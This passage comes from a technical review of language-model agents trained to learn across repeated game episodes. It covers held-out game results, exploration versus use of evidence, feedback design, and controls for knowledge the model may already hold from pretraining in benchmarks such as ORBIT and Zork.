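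The number-guessing scores are also lower than a simple strategy would earn. Halving the range with every guess finds a number from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses, which earns at least 0.80 per game, or 8.0 over ten games, without learning anything about the rule. The trained agent earned 6.11. It improved during the trial but still averaged only 0.59 in the last game. As in Alchemy, comparing agents only with each other would hide how far they are from good play.

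In the secretary problem, the best candidate under the held-out rule always comes last, so an agent that rejects everyone else earns the maximum of 10. All three agents scored less than 5. The difficulty here may be gathering evidence, because an agent that accepts someone early never sees the remaining candidates and so can't discover that the last one is the best.

Mittal and colleagues measured exploration separately from the use of evidence by having one agent play the first K games and then giving its full history to another agent, which played the rest. With the second agent fixed, differences in reward in the later games reflect how useful the histories from different first agents were. Varying the second agent instead, with the first fixed, shows how well each one uses what the first agent found.

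In number guessing, later rewards were 0.7% to 17.4% higher with histories from the agent trained on complete trials than with histories from the agent trained on single games. They were 13% to 30% higher when the agent trained on complete trials played the later games. That agent therefore explored slightly better, but its main advantage was in playing the later games.

This advantage probably doesn't come from better play in general. Under the training rules, the reported gains and final rewards imply that both agents earned about 0.35 in the first game. The agent trained on complete trials then improved, while the other got slightly worse. Some of the difference may come from being used to long histories, though, because the agent trained on single games never saw one in training.

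Generalising to a kind of game absent from training was much harder. Mittal and colleagues trained on three kinds of game and tested on the fourth, holding out each of the four in turn.

| Held-out game | Untrained | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary problem | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

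Training on the other games produced 2% to 25% of the improvement that came from including the game itself. This test doesn't include an agent trained on single games for comparison, so even that improvement might come from following instructions better.

Another experiment varied the feedback between games. Agents that were told only whether they had succeeded did better across different test conditions than agents that also saw the correct answer. When Mittal and colleagues stopped showing the answers at test time, the second group's total reward fell by about 0.5, apparently because those agents had come to rely on them.

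### What a model may already know

Mastermind, Wordle and *Zork* are widely discussed online, so a language model was probably trained on their rules, advice on how to play and, for *Zork*, complete solutions. Keeping a game out of meta-training does not remove this knowledge. A high held-out score could therefore come from pretraining instead of an ability to learn new tasks.

The objection is most serious when the answer itself could appear in the pretraining text. The puzzles in *Zork 3* are the same for every player, so a model could have memorised their solutions. ORBIT's Mastermind codes and mazes are random, so a model can't learn from pretraining which one it will face. The objection is similarly weak for LatentGym's sets of numbers, although a model could easily guess some of its other rules, such as words that end in "able".

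Knowledge of strategy is harder to exclude. A model can learn how to eliminate codes from pretraining text about Mastermind. The best control is to compare the trained agent with the same model before training, and with a version that had ordinary training on the same games. ORBIT includes both comparisons, and all three agents share the same pretraining. Meta-TTL controls for prior knowledge by comparing its improved meta-prompt with an unimproved one, since GPT-5 can use any memorised *Zork* solution under either.

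These controls show that meta-training caused the improvement, but it may have worked by teaching the model to apply knowledge from pretraining. On cooling tasks, the reflector of Shalev and colleagues advised the actor to look for the fridge. No training task involved cooling, so the reflector must have learned the connection between fridges and cooling in pretraining or from the attempts it read. Even the untrained reflector raised success on these tasks from 13% to 39%, and training added another 9 points. An agent that depends on such knowledge may adapt well to new household chores but badly to a game with invented rules.

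Improvement across episodes is evidence that an agent learns during the trial, because what it already knows should raise its score from the first episode. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model playing *Zork 3* might recognise a room in the second episode and only then remember the solution. Retrying also raises cumulative scores such as LaMer's, whether or not the agent learns anything. ORBIT's Mastermind result avoids both problems because the codes are random, each episode is scored separately, and the agent beat the best possible memoryless player. Prior knowledge may have helped the agent interpret the clues, but it could only get those clues during the trial.

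Changing the rules as well as the answers would make the test stricter. For example, the reply in Mastermind could count the digits that are exactly one too high. The model would then have to work out a strategy from the new rules, and comparing ORBIT with the untrained model would show whether ORBIT's advantage extends to games nobody has written about.
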